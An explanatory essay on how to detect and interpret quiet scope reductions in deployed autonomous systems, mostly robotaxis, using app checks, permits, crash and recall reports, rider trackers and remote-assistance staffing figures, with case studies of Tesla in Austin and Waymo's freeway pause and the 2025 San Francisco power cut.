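# Quiet scope reductions in deployed autonomous systems and what they reveal about safety claims

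## What a scope reduction is and why its cause is hard to see

Autonomous systems act for long stretches without a person directing each step. Some are physical, such as robotaxis, driverless trucks, delivery drones and warehouse robots. Others are software agents that book travel or write and run code for a user. Companies tend to launch these systems in narrow conditions and widen those conditions as their confidence grows, but some later narrow them. A scope reduction is a cut, made after launch, in where, when or how a system may act without a person.

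A robotaxi app might offer a passenger a twenty-minute freeway trip to the airport on Monday, then on Friday offer only a forty-minute trip on city streets, without giving a reason. The company may have found that its cars misread roadworks, an insurer may have objected, or freeway trips may have cost more than they earned. The company may also have cut nothing, so the missing route is weak evidence of a scope reduction or its cause. When Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, opened Bay Area freeways to its passengers, it gave only some of them access at first, and it matched them with a freeway trip only when that route was "meaningfully faster", according to KQED's *Waymo Expands Service to Bay Area Freeways and San José Airport*. They also had to select a freeway preference in the app, as *Self-Driving Cars on U.S. Freeways* notes.

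### Domains, claims and cases

The operational design domain is the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which an automated driving system has approval to operate. Usage varies a little, and in the California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, the term covers the conditions a system is "specifically designed to function" in, with approval coming afterwards. The conditions engineers designed for, those the regulator permits and those in which the company currently offers service are distinct, because a company can reduce the last without changing the other two.

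That gap is one reason scope reductions escape notice. The California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires a manufacturer to get an amended permit before it adds a road type, enters a new area or raises its vehicles' top speed by more than 15 miles per hour. Dropping a road type is not on the list of changes that require an amendment, although any change to the permitted days or hours is. The department can also penalise a manufacturer that fails to report changes to its application details within ten business days, but those reports go to the department, not to passengers.

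A safety claim is a public statement that a system is safe enough, or safer than people, under stated or implied conditions. Those conditions tend to get lost. While pausing freeway service in May 2026, Waymo stated that its vehicles safely navigate construction zones "more than 10,000 times each day", according to the San Francisco news site SFist (2026). That figure may well be right, but it does not distinguish coned-off lanes on side streets from closed freeways, and the problems were on freeways.

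A safety claim should rest on a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a defined use. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar et al., 2023), which sets out Waymo's method, quotes the industry standard UL 4600. That standard ties the argument to "a given application in a given environment". Safe here means free of unreasonable risk, not of all risk. Because the argument is tied to an environment, a good case for city streets proves little about freeways, and a company that stops driving on freeways no longer relies on the freeway part of its argument but keeps the rest. The same idea applies to AI models, whose environment includes who can use them and how, as *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) points out.

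Regulators also use safety cases. A United Nations forum adopted the first international rules for fully driverless systems on June 24, 2026 and built them around the safety case, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). California now requires a comprehensive description of one before it issues a deployment permit. But outsiders rarely get to read a full safety case. Favarò and colleagues, for example, say their paper describes methods and does not include the safety case itself. So when a company cuts back, the public usually cannot look up which step of the argument failed, or whether any did.

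### Where the people are

"Without a person" is ambiguous, because people can support a system from several positions. An in-vehicle monitor is an employee who rides in the vehicle and can stop it or take over. Companies also call this employee an "observer" or "safety driver". California requires its "test driver" to sit in the driver's seat, ready to take control immediately, but an employee in the back of a truck cab can do much less in an emergency.

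In remote assistance, a person elsewhere answers the system's queries or suggests a path, but the system still does the driving. In remote driving, that person controls the vehicle's movement directly. According to *Remote Assistance or Remote Driving* (Hans and Walter, 2025), a remote driver can take over a moving vehicle before a difficult stretch and drive it for miles. With remote assistance, the vehicle must stop safely before the assistant can mark waypoints or correct its interpretation of a sign or lane. Hans works for Vay, a company that sells remote driving, and the paper favours that product, but California's legal definitions distinguish the two in much the same way.

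Waymo says in the 2023 paper that its remote staff give information and direction but never drive. Press accounts are less precise. SFist described a passenger's video as showing a Waymo "taken over" by a remote operator, which doesn't tell a reader whether the operator drove the car or only gave it information and direction. If a company quietly moved from occasional assistance to constant supervision, it would greatly reduce its cars' autonomy, but passengers would still see an empty driver's seat.

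### Four forms of retreat

1. **Fewer places or conditions.** The system loses a road type, a district, the night hours or operation in rain.
2. **People put back.** A monitor returns to the cab, or remote staff take on decisions that the system used to make. For a software agent the equivalent is a new approval step, a point at which the agent must wait for a person's consent before acting.
3. **Features removed.** The system runs where it ran before but can no longer do some particular thing, such as steer with the driver's hands off the wheel or make a payment.
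4. **Service withdrawn.** The company leaves a city, a customer or the whole business.

California's DMV can similarly restrict a permit to a smaller domain or shorter hours, or require a test driver or support person in the vehicle. In worse cases, it can suspend or revoke the permit. It can also reduce the daily fleet, but that is not a scope reduction in the sense used here because each mile remains as risky as before. Half as many cars doing the same things on the same roads will have roughly half as many crashes because the exposure (the miles or trips over which one counts incidents) has halved.

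Companies can also substitute one form of scope reduction for another. A firm worried about night driving can end service at dusk or keep driving at night with a human monitor in the car. The app shows the first change immediately, but the public may not learn of the second until a passenger photographs the monitor.

### Degrees of quiet

Few scope reductions are completely secret. Some are unannounced, and users infer them from missing options. Others are announced without a reason, or with one too vague to check. For example, Axios' *Aurora's driverless trucks have a human observer behind the wheel again* reports that the trucking company Aurora put an observer back in the driver's seat at a manufacturer's request, citing "certain prototype parts" that it did not describe.

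In other cases the company explains the cause later, in a regulatory filing. Waymo attributed its May 2026 freeway pause to "recent technical learnings" about construction zones. On June 17, it reported to NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator, that its cars might enter such zones and drive through them at speed (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*, 2026).

Waymo, quoted in eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall*, says it proactively notified state and federal regulators, so officials may have known much more than passengers did. Officials can also be slow to publish. California's order restricting Waymo's freeway driving was dated November 11, 2026 and became public six days later, according to Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026).

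A company's silence about why it reduced scope is poor evidence of guilt or of any particular cause, because silence is about equally likely under every explanation. The company may say little because its engineers have not yet found the fault, because a contract forbids it to discuss a partner, because its lawyers expect a lawsuit, or because it would rather not tell investors that a route loses money.

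### Three explanations and what each predicts

Most scope reductions result from a safety problem, efforts to manage liability, economics, or some mixture of these. Outsiders seldom see the decision being made, but each cause should leave different evidence if it is the main one.

Suppose first that the system did something dangerous, or that the company learned it could. Then an incident, a near miss or a bad test result came before the cut, even if it became public only afterwards. The cut should match the hazard. If the software mishandles freeway roadworks, the cars should stop using freeways but keep serving the streets, and this should happen in every city that runs the same software, including cities where nothing has gone wrong. A repair should follow. In the United States it may come with a recall report, in which the manufacturer describes a safety defect, its chronology and its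 remedy. Service should return after the repair, probably in stages. If it returns with no sign of a repair, the safety explanation becomes less likely.

Managing liability means reducing the chance that the company, a supplier or an insurer has to pay or take the blame when something goes wrong. A company can cut scope for this reason without any new hazard. The cut would probably come shortly after a change in somebody's legal position, such as a lawsuit, a contract up for renewal or an objection from the vehicle's manufacturer. Legal responsibility would then determine where the cut applies. For example, one partner's vehicles might get a human monitor while the same software runs unattended on another's, or a feature might disappear in one state but remain across the border on the same kind of road. The system's behaviour may not change at all, and the company may publicly insist that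 the monitor is unnecessary.

If the cause is economic, the service cost more than it brought in, or the company wanted to spend the money on something else. Cuts should then fall on routes with little demand and sites that are expensive to run, whatever their safety record, and come around the time of layoffs, a failed funding round or a change of strategy. The company doesn't announce a repair, and it often gives no date for resuming service.

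Cost and safety are hard to separate as causes because the cost may come from keeping the system safe. Imagine a drone service that closes because it needs one employee to watch each drone. It needs that many because nobody has shown that it is safe with fewer. The closure would go down in the accounts as an economic decision, but anyone judging the company's safety claim needs to know that the claim depended on those employees.

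None of these traces is conclusive. Layoffs and lawsuits are common enough that one will often coincide with a scope reduction by chance, and a company with a safety problem may not disclose the incident. Which parts of the service were cut is probably better evidence, because a company cannot easily hide which roads its cars no longer drive on.

The causes also affect one another. A crash brings a lawsuit, the lawsuit raises the insurance premium, and the higher premium makes a marginal route unprofitable. Asking whether the retreat would have happened without a given cause is therefore more useful than arguing about which cause was the "real" one. The roadworks fault, for example, was necessary if poor revenue and nervous lawyers alone would not have taken the cars off the freeway that month.

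This question is known to mislead when two causes were each sufficient. If either one were removed, the reduction would still have happened, so neither appears to be a cause. It then helps to ask about a more specific event. For example, weak revenue might have ended freeway trips in two cities at the end of the quarter, while the fault ended them everywhere overnight.

### Test phases and bad weather

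A scope reduction is a retreat from an earlier state that the company had presented as launched. A company that starts small has not reduced anything. Waymo's launch announcement, *Taking riders further, safely with freeways* (2025), promised freeway access to "a growing number of public riders", so a passenger without it that winter was still waiting. Testing is not a reduction either, because California licenses it separately from deployment and an employee behind the wheel of a test car is there by design. Aurora's observers were already riding in the back of the cab on trips likely to meet bad weather, which was planned practice, so the reduction was the move to the driver's seat.

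Routine weather pauses are not scope reductions either, because a system that stops for a storm outside its approved domain is working as intended. In California this is fairly easy to check in principle, because permit applicants must list in advance the conditions, including bad weather, in which their vehicles cannot operate reliably.

Real cases are harder to classify. In May 2026 Waymo paused service in Dallas and Houston during severe weather (Tolomia, 2026, *Waymo is halting all U.S. freeway rides and pausing Atlanta service*). It also paused service in Atlanta, where an unoccupied car had stopped in flood water. Earlier that month the company had recalled about 3,800 robotaxis because of the risk that they would enter flooded roads (Roy and Gomes, 2026, Reuters). On these accounts, the Texas pauses look like ordinary caution about a storm, while the Atlanta pause looks more like a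 retreat, because the car had failed to stay out of conditions it should have avoided. One practical test is whether service resumes when the weather clears, which makes it a weather pause, or has to wait for new software, which means something in the system fell short.

### Why a clean record proves little

A company that has never reduced its scope is not necessarily safer than one that has. It may have launched on only a few slow, sunny streets and have little to cut, or it may never have removed its monitors and so cannot reduce its scope by putting them back.

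Whether a company reduces its scope also depends on how far its cars have driven. Suppose two companies run software with the same fault, which appears on average once in a million miles. After 100,000 miles, the smaller company has about a one-in-ten chance of having encountered it. After ten million miles, the larger one should have encountered it about ten times. The larger company reduces its scope while the smaller one has a clean record, even though their cars are equally dangerous per mile.

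A company might also recognise the fault and carry on as before, and for a while its public record would look just like that of a company whose system had no fault. The rules can even discourage companies from disclosing faults. The California DMV may immediately suspend vehicles that are under an open federal recall related to their automated driving system, so a manufacturer that formally reports a defect gives the regulator grounds to stop its cars.

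## Finding a reduction and establishing what changed

The first step is to establish that a company really retreated, because some apparent retreats only reflect a change in how many people were watching. It makes sense to start with the records that change fastest. A robotaxi app can change on the day of the cut but may not explain why. A recall report explains the reason in some detail, but often weeks later, and only if the company has concluded that there is a safety defect.

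### Apps, maps and archived pages

The quickest check is to request a trip between the same two addresses at the same hour, on several days and from more than one account, and take a screenshot each time. If a freeway route disappears for every account, the company has probably changed something. One refusal means little, since a company may offer a route to only some passengers, as Waymo did with Bay Area freeways.

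Heavy demand can also look like a withdrawal. Robotaxi Tracker, a crowdsourced website that follows Tesla's and Waymo's fleets, automatically checks Tesla's wait times from fixed points in each service area. According to its *Methodology*, a point counts as available only when the check returns a wait in minutes. The site records a "high demand" message as unavailable, so a busy Saturday night and a suspended service can produce the same entry.

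A service map shows the outer boundary of the service area, but usually not which roads the cars use inside it. Maps made by outsiders have the same weakness. Vital City's *Methodology* (2026) describes a carefully sourced map of Waymo's US operations, which sorts cities into three groups: open to the public, announced for 2026, and tested without a commercial service. If robotaxis in a city open to the public stopped using freeways, the city would stay in the first group.

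Comparing dated copies of a company's help pages in the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine can help an outsider date a change. If the copy from March 3 mentions freeways and the copy from March 20 doesn't, the company edited the page between those dates. But it may have changed the service earlier, possibly by months, without updating the page. The archive also misses whatever appears only inside an app.

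### Permits, registers and crash reports

A voluntary cut may not appear in a company's permit, since California doesn't require an amendment to drop a road type. A permit restriction is easier to find, but only once the regulator publishes it.

Operators' reports to regulators can reveal a complete withdrawal. Our World in Data's *Total monthly distance traveled by passengers in California's driverless taxis* (2026) includes figures from Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, until Cruise suspended its service in October 2023. But a statewide total would barely change if cars stopped using one stretch of freeway, and this total leaves out empty cars and test rides.

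Texas has a register of driverless vehicles, which Tesla fills in for its own fleet. *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas* (Hale, 2026) reports that in late November 2026 the register listed 1,107 Cybercabs, Tesla's two-seat taxis without a steering wheel or pedals. Tesla had added 285 of them in one day, and riders had logged 518 of the total. The register is up to date, but it doesn't show which of the listed cars carry passengers.

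Federal crash reports can show whether a system was running without a monitor. Companies generally have five days to report a crash to NHTSA (Fortune, 2026), but the public data appear later. In late November, *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a newsletter article critical of Tesla, used data on crashes up to September. It counted 19 Tesla robotaxi crashes with a monitor aboard and 24 without. The first of those 24 was in May 2026, although unsupervised rides had begun in January, so crash data are a poor way to date a change when few cars are running.

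These reports don't include the miles driven, and companies can ask NHTSA to withhold the crash narrative. In February 2026, every Tesla narrative was still redacted as confidential, according to EVXL's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Crash Every 57,000 Miles* (2026), while Waymo and several other companies described their crashes in detail. Narratives matter because the standard fields can be wrong. In two Tesla reports that Motorhead examined, only the narrative mentioned that a remote operator was driving.

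Companies also revise their reports. EVXL found that Tesla updated its report on a July 2025 crash five months later, adding minor injuries and a hospitalisation. Anyone relying on this data should keep a dated copy and download the data again later to check for changes.

### How to read a recall report

Federal rules give a manufacturer five working days to file a recall report after it determines that a safety defect exists. The clock starts with that decision, not with the first incident, so a company can pull its cars off a road well before it has to file anything. The main fields are these:

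- **Report number and submission date.** Waymo's construction-zone recall is 26E035. The 26 is the year and the E stands for equipment, here the driving system, while a V would mean a vehicle recall. The submission date is almost never the date of the scope reduction.
- **Population.** This gives the number of vehicles or systems covered, and often the software versions. If it matches the whole fleet, the hazard is not peculiar to one city, even if all the incidents happened there.
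- **Estimated percentage with the defect.** A bad batch of bolts might affect 2 percent of the cars. When every car runs the same software the figure is normally 100 percent, which means that any of them could make the error, not that they make it often.
- **Description of the defect and the risk.** The useful details are the conditions: the type of road, the speed, the weather. They show how much of the operational design domain the company thinks the fault affects, which an outsider can compare with what the company cut.
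- **Chronology.** The company lists the main events that led to its decision, with dates. It may include the first incident, the internal investigation and the day the company restricted its cars, which is often the best available date for a scope reduction. But the company chooses which events count as the main ones.
- **Remedy.** A restriction on where the cars drive reduces the risk without repairing the software. If the report describes only a restriction, or promises a fix later, the reduction is still in force. If it describes a finished update, it may still not say whether the old service has resumed.
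- **Notification dates.** These matter when thousands of private owners need to visit a dealer. A robotaxi company usually runs its own fleet and can update the cars itself, so this field adds little.

A recall report seldom covers revenue, insurance or a partner's objections. If a company reduces a system's scope for one of those reasons, or decides that its problem is not a safety defect, there will be no recall report.

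### Company figures and rider logs

Securities filings are slower and less specific. Large US-listed companies have 40 days after the end of a quarter to file their results and 60 days after the end of the year to file their annual report, although they must disclose certain major events within four business days. Filings can show losses, write-downs and new warnings to investors. They rarely include details about a particular road or city, and Alphabet doesn't report Waymo as a separate business.

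Executives sometimes give more detail on earnings calls. On its July 2026 call, Tesla reported "zero notable incidents" over 380,000 unsupervised miles in six cities, according to Fox Business' *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*. Tesla has not defined "notable". By Motorhead's count, the federal reports include three driverless crashes a month from May to July. That count is consistent with Tesla's statement only if none of the crashes before the call was notable.

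Some companies also publish their mileage. Lambert (2026) explains in *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* that Tesla releases driverless miles weekly, while Waymo's figures come out about three months after each quarter. When Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, declared victory in Austin in October, he compared Tesla's best week with Waymo's average for April to June. The same mismatch could make a company appear to shrink when its rival had only published newer numbers.

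Rider logs are often the only public evidence of whether a monitor is in the car. They appear within days, but they can't show whether someone is supervising remotely, and they are slow to reflect a car's disappearance. Robotaxi Tracker's mileage estimates treat a car as active until 30 days after its last sighting. The site also warns that its counts "may significantly undercount the actual fleet size".

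### Tesla's monitors in Austin

Tesla's robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, shows how hard these records can be to interpret. It began in June 2025 with invited customers, a flat $4.20 fare and a safety monitor in every car, according to S&P Global's *Tesla launches driverless Model Y robo-taxi service in Austin with safety monitors*. The monitor sat in the front passenger seat with a finger on a button that would stop the car.

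On September 1, 2025, Tesla added highways and moved the monitor to the driver's seat, according to *Tesla moves ‘Robotaxi’ safety monitor from passenger to driver’s seat* in Electrek, a news site on electric vehicles. Speed is the obvious explanation, since a stop button is a poor safeguard at 70 miles per hour, when someone may need to steer. Another possible explanation is a Texas law, Senate Bill 2807, which took effect the same day and set stricter requirements for cars that drive themselves without human oversight. Electrek suggested that with an employee at the wheel, Tesla's system would count as driver assistance, so Tesla could keep operating without meeting those requirements.

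If highway speed was the reason for putting monitors behind the wheel, they should sit there only on trips that use highways, whereas if the law was the reason, they should sit there on every trip. In January 2026, Electrek's *Tesla starts Robotaxi rides without safety monitor in Austin* described the front passenger seat as the monitor's usual place. That is only a passing description, but it fits the highway explanation better.

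Tesla widened the domain and gave the monitor more control on the same day. The service map alone would therefore show an expansion, even though the monitor's change of seat was a retreat. For trips on city streets, the move was a small scope reduction if the monitor changed seats there too. It was not a reduction for highway trips, which Tesla had not offered before.

Rides without a monitor in the car began on January 22, 2026. *Tesla Robotaxi Rides Without Safety Monitors Begin in Austin* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI, wrote that only "a few" cars would run this way at first and that their share would grow. Electrek later reported videos of black Teslas with monitors inside closely following these cars, and concluded that Tesla had merely moved its monitors to another vehicle. The videos support that conclusion for the rides they show, but they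 don't show how many rides had a trailing car or when the practice ended. Neither the app nor the Texas register would provide that information.

### Eight cars, then fifty-four, then eight

A few months later, the fleet seemed to be shrinking. Robotaxi Tracker's count of unsupervised cars in Austin had peaked at eight, but Jalopnik's *Tesla's 'Fleet' Of Unsupervised Robotaxis In Texas Appears To Have Been Cut* reported that only four were left. The count fell because nobody had logged the other four for 30 days. Tesla might have parked them, put monitors back in them or sent them to another city, or they might still have been operating unnoticed. Of these possibilities, only putting the monitors back would clearly be a scope reduction.

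In June the count was about 20, according to *奥斯汀全域解锁无人Robotaxi服务* (刘, 2026), an article in China's National Business Daily. Tesla had just extended unsupervised service to the whole Austin metropolitan area. The article also reported that Tesla had withdrawn 158 cars, all with safety staff aboard, from the San Francisco Bay Area. A national count of Tesla robotaxis would therefore have fallen even as the area served without safety monitors grew.

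In August, Robotaxi Tracker logged 170 Austin rides over two weeks, in 54 different cars, and none had a monitor. A week earlier, the site had shown only 28 unsupervised cars across six markets, according to Engadget's *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (2026). Some of the increase came from better measurement. Ethan McKanna, the site's creator, had found that some of its data were lagging and changed the sources, according to The Next Web's *Tesla’s Austin robotaxis are now fully driverless, tracking shows*. McKanna had also spent the summer as an intern on Tesla's robotaxi team, but riders' posts elsewhere supported the site's finding.

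The count passed 100 in early September, when Tesla invited supporters to Austin for the Cybercab's launch. By September 22 it had fallen to eight cars seen carrying passengers in the previous week. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla's active robotaxi fleet in Austin crashes back to 8 vehicles*, took this as a sign that the launch had been mostly for show, but also mentioned that ride videos dried up once Tesla's "influencers" had left the city. If the people who film and log rides go home, the count will fall even if every car keeps running.

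Tesla's mileage makes a fleet of eight hard to believe. The company had announced its first million unsupervised miles by September 3 (Dow, 2026, *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles*), and Motorhead puts the total through September at nearly two million. That leaves almost a million miles for the rest of the month, across all cities. If eight cars in Austin had driven even half of those miles, each would have averaged around 90 miles per hour, day and night. The tracker's figure covers only one week, so a brief dip in fleet size is possible. But Tesla reported 438,000 driverless miles in Austin alone for the week ending October 18. A car averaging 20 miles per hour for 20 hours a day would cover 2,800 miles in a week, so Tesla would have needed more than 150 cars.

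Those figures come from Tesla, which has an interest in reporting large ones. But volunteers could much more easily miss a hundred cars than a listed company could invent hundreds of thousands of miles every week.

By early December, Tesla showed no sign of retreating in Austin. Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* reports that the company had extended its service area there to the northern suburbs of Round Rock and Cedar Park, and that Robotaxi Tracker listed more than 1,300 Tesla vehicles across all markets. The ten million miles are harder to interpret because Tesla didn't make clear whether they include rides with monitors or earlier testing.

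### What a sample of rides can show

The 170 monitor-free rides look like strong evidence that Tesla had stopped using monitors in Austin. If a share *p* of all rides still had one, the chance of finding none in 170 random rides would be (1 − *p*)^170, which falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 1.8 percent. A statistical shortcut called the rule of three gives the same result. If *n* random observations include no case of something, its true rate is below about 3/*n* with 95 percent confidence, and 3/170 is about 1.8 percent.

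But the rides were not a random sample. They came mainly from people who use the tracker, who may live in certain neighbourhoods or travel at certain hours. If Tesla kept monitors only for rainy nights, these riders could have missed every monitored ride. The rides also came from only 54 cars. If Tesla assigned monitors by car instead of by ride, there were only 54 observations, and the limit rises to 3/54, or about 5.6 percent of cars, assuming the cars were a random sample.

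The number of different cars that volunteers see also depends on how many rides they log. Suppose that 50 cars are running, each equally likely to serve any ride, and volunteers log 20 rides. A given car has a 49-in-50 chance of missing each ride, so its chance of missing all 20 is (49/50)^20, or about 67 percent. The volunteers should see about a third of the fleet, or 17 cars. With 170 rides they would see about 48. If logging fell from 170 rides to 20, the drop from 48 cars to 17 could be mistaken for a large cut in the fleet, even though all 50 cars were still running.

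On the same assumptions, nine logged rides would involve about eight different cars. The tracker found eight in late September, but that count is almost meaningless without the number of rides. The August count was much more reliable because 170 rides were spread over 54 cars. Many cars appeared several times, which suggests that few were missing. If every car had been equally likely to appear, the fleet would have been about 57. It could have been larger if some cars worked less often or in places where nobody logged rides.

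### A record to fill in

After the evidence is collected, a short table can keep what changed separate from theories about why. Each change gets its own row, dated by when the service changed rather than when a filing or article appeared. The last column is only for the company's explanation. If the sources show fewer sightings but no change in what the cars are allowed to do, the table should record both facts.

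| Old scope | New scope | Date | Source | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austin streets, monitor in passenger seat | Highways added, monitor in driver's seat | September 1, 2025 | Electrek | None quoted |
| Monitor in every car | No monitor in "a few" cars; trailing cars on some rides | January 22, 2026 | Claims Journal; Electrek | None quoted for the trailing cars |
| Unsupervised rides in Austin | No change established; sightings fell from over 100 cars to 8 | By September 22, 2026 | Lambert | None quoted |

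## Measuring how much work people still do

A system can appear to the customer to work alone when the human work has only moved elsewhere. On some of Tesla's early Austin rides without a monitor in the car, for example, the monitor followed in another car. The work can also move to a remote desk, where staff answer requests from many vehicles, or to a review queue, where they check a system's decisions after the customer has left.

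One way to compare these arrangements is to count the minutes of human attention per hour of vehicle operation. A monitor supplies 60 minutes whether sitting in the vehicle or in a following car, so moving the monitor to the following car saves no labour. A remote employee who constantly watches four vehicles supplies 15 minutes to each, and one who only answers requests may supply a minute or two. The measure leaves out how much the system depends on this attention. A few seconds of advice may be a convenience, or the system may be unable to continue without it.

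### What happens during a request

In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey (2026) of Massachusetts sent 14 questions about remote staff to seven companies that run or test autonomous vehicles. Aurora (2026) and the other six replied by late March, and their letters describe the job in unusual detail. A typical request for remote assistance goes roughly like this:

1. The car meets something its software cannot interpret with confidence. Motional, a robotaxi company, gives the example of unusual traffic controls in a pickup area. The car stops safely and sends a request, along with a view of the scene and a proposed plan.
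2. The company's system assigns the request to a free employee. At Waymo this must be somebody with certification for that type of request, since checking whether a cabin is clean takes less training than suggesting a path around an obstacle.
3. The employee approves the plan or suggests another. In Motional's example, the employee suggests two lane changes in a row to get past a blocked area.
4. The driving software compares the suggestion with what the sensors detect at that moment. If there is an object in the path, the car stays put. Waymo describes a car that delayed taking a suggested route because a cyclist was about to cross it.
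5. The car moves off, the employee becomes available for another request and the company logs the exchange. If nobody can solve the problem remotely, Motional may send a field crew.

Waymo says its software may send a request to a person even when it could confidently proceed, and that the car can keep driving while it waits for an answer. In the "vast majority" of cases, it says, the software resolves the situation before the person answers. Counting answers would therefore be more informative than counting requests, which would overstate how much people do.

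Delay is a much bigger problem for remote driving than for remote assistance, because remote driving needs a continuous stream of video in one direction and steering and braking commands in the other. Waymo's median one-way delay to its overseas staff is 250 milliseconds. With that connection, a car at 30 miles per hour would travel 11 feet before each video frame reached a remote driver, and about another 11 feet while the driver's command travelled back. With remote assistance, an old picture may produce a bad suggestion, but the software has a chance to reject it.

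Tesla was the only one of the seven to report that its remote staff may take direct control on the road, which it describes as a last resort for moving a stuck car. Staff can take over only when the car is moving at 2 miles per hour or less, and the car then cannot exceed 10. Waymo's remote staff have a tool that can prompt a stopped car to move onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 miles per hour, with the steering at fixed angles. Waymo says it has never used the tool outside training.

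The two kinds of help can be hard to tell apart in practice, as Markey pointed out in the letter. If the software accepts nearly every path an employee draws, the employee is in effect choosing where the car goes. None of the companies published how often their software accepts these paths.

### What the seven companies disclosed

The table combines the companies' letters with figures that some companies later gave Markey's staff. The senator's office published those figures on March 31 in its report *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026). Delays are one-way, in milliseconds (ms).

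| Company | Where remote staff work | Driving licence | Delay | Direct control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Texas, Pennsylvania | US | Not given | No |
| May Mobility | Michigan | US | 100–140 ms; 500 ms at worst | No |
| Motional | Nevada | US, with a few exceptions for disability | 300 ms from the car, 80 ms to it | No |
| Nuro | United States | US | 200 ms | No |
| Tesla | Texas, California | US, held for at least three years | Not given | Yes, up to 10 mph |
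| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan, the Philippines | Philippine for overseas staff | 150 ms in the US, 250 ms overseas | No, apart from the unused 2 mph tool |
| Zoox | United States | US | 333 ms at worst | No |

Markey's office treats the spread in delays as a serious risk and cites research suggesting that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. But it acknowledges that nobody has established how much delay is dangerous for remote assistance, which is what these companies mostly do. The figures leave out the time a request spends waiting for a free employee. On an ordinary day, Waymo's whole exchange takes "a matter of seconds" on average. A queue can add minutes, which matters far more than the extra tenth of a second it takes to reach the Philippines.

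All seven companies declined to disclose how often their staff intervene. Waymo argued that the figure would reveal its engineering progress and growth plans to competitors. It also called the raw number of requests immaterial, saying its software resolves most of them itself. May Mobility objected that its rate changes quickly and that companies count differently, so a comparison could mislead. Nuro cited security and privacy concerns, and Tesla cited trade secrets. Aurora wrote only that the frequency "varies".

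Monthly figures for interventions per mile would probably be useful to a rival, but a regulator could collect them in confidence. A common definition would deal with May Mobility's objection. Waymo's point that some requests resolve themselves is a good reason to publish the number of answers alongside the number of requests, rather than withhold both.

Motional did offer one trend. In 2022, about 90 percent of its remote interactions involved unusual stationary obstacles, and now about 6 percent do. These are shares of an unknown total, so they don't show whether human work fell. Suppose Motional had 90 obstacle requests and 10 others over some number of miles in 2022. If the other requests stayed at 10 over the same distance, obstacle requests would have had to fall from 90 to fewer than one to make up 6 percent. Either Motional almost eliminated obstacle requests or other kinds of request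 grew, and the percentages can't show which.

Markey's office sees the refusals as grounds for doubting how autonomous the cars are. They are weak evidence of that, because all seven companies refused, so if their rates differ, those with lower rates refused too. In a letter asking NHTSA to investigate, Markey (2026) conceded that remote staff are "not inherently unsafe" and may be an important backup. He also planned legislation on where they work, their qualifications, delay and reporting (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026).

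The report's strongest evidence concerns the fourth step above, in which the software checks the employee's advice. All the companies said their software would not act on unsafe advice. But the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents, found that a Waymo car had passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote employee. Software can check whether a cyclist is in a suggested path. But if it asked for help because it couldn't interpret the scene, it has much less information with which to detect that the employee has misinterpreted it. The Waymo case shows that the check can fail, although a single case can't show how often this happens.

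### How many people a fleet needs

By Little's law, the average number of people busy equals the number of requests per hour multiplied by the average length of a request in hours. Suppose 1,000 vehicles each make two requests an hour and each request takes a person 45 seconds. That is 2,000 requests an hour, each lasting 1/80 of an hour, so 25 people are busy on average.

A company needs more than 25 people on shift, or a queue will form whenever requests run slightly above average. Managers plan for a target occupancy, the share of a shift that staff spend handling requests. At 50 percent occupancy, the fleet needs 50 people on shift. Covering those positions around the clock would take about 210 employees working 40-hour weeks, before accounting for holidays and sick leave.

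Fifty seats look like more than enough if the requests are independent of one another. The number of people busy at any given moment would follow a Poisson distribution with an average of 25 and a standard deviation of 5, and the chance that all 50 are busy would be less than one in 100,000.

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the company had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars. If every car was on the road, that is an average of at most 1.4 minutes of attention per vehicle-hour. If only half were, it is still less than three minutes. The assistants can't be watching every car continuously, which supports Waymo's description of their job.

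The headcount is much less useful for estimating how often staff help the cars, and only Waymo knows the actual rate. Its cars were driving more than four million miles a week, or about 24,000 an hour. If each answer took 45 seconds and staff were busy half the time, they could give 2,800 answers an hour, or one every eight or nine miles. If each answer took ten seconds, they could give one every two miles. If staff were idle for most of their shifts, the rate would be far lower.

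This calculation no longer holds when many cars need help for the same reason. In the imaginary fleet of 1,000, a power cut might darken the traffic lights around 300 cars. Each would then need a person's confirmation at every dark junction, with junctions a minute's drive apart. The other 700 cars would keep 17 or 18 people busy as usual, leaving about 32 who can answer roughly 43 requests a minute.

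Staff answer 43 requests a minute, so each of the 300 cars gets an answer about every seven minutes. It drives for one of those minutes and waits at a junction for the other six. To answer every request immediately, the company would need nearly 150 people, three times its normal shift.

### The San Francisco power cut

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but it sometimes asks remote staff to confirm that the car should proceed. Waymo (2026) explained in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission that the car waits for an answer in those cases. Waymo had introduced these confirmations "out of an abundance of caution" during its early deployment, according to its *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), and they had worked in smaller power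 cuts.

Traffic lights began to fail around noon. Before 11 PM, 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area, and Waymo reports no notable trouble at dark lights for the first few hours. At about 5 PM, requests rose far above normal and answers slowed. Some cars sat at junctions, adding to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 PM and began parking cars or calling them back to their depots.

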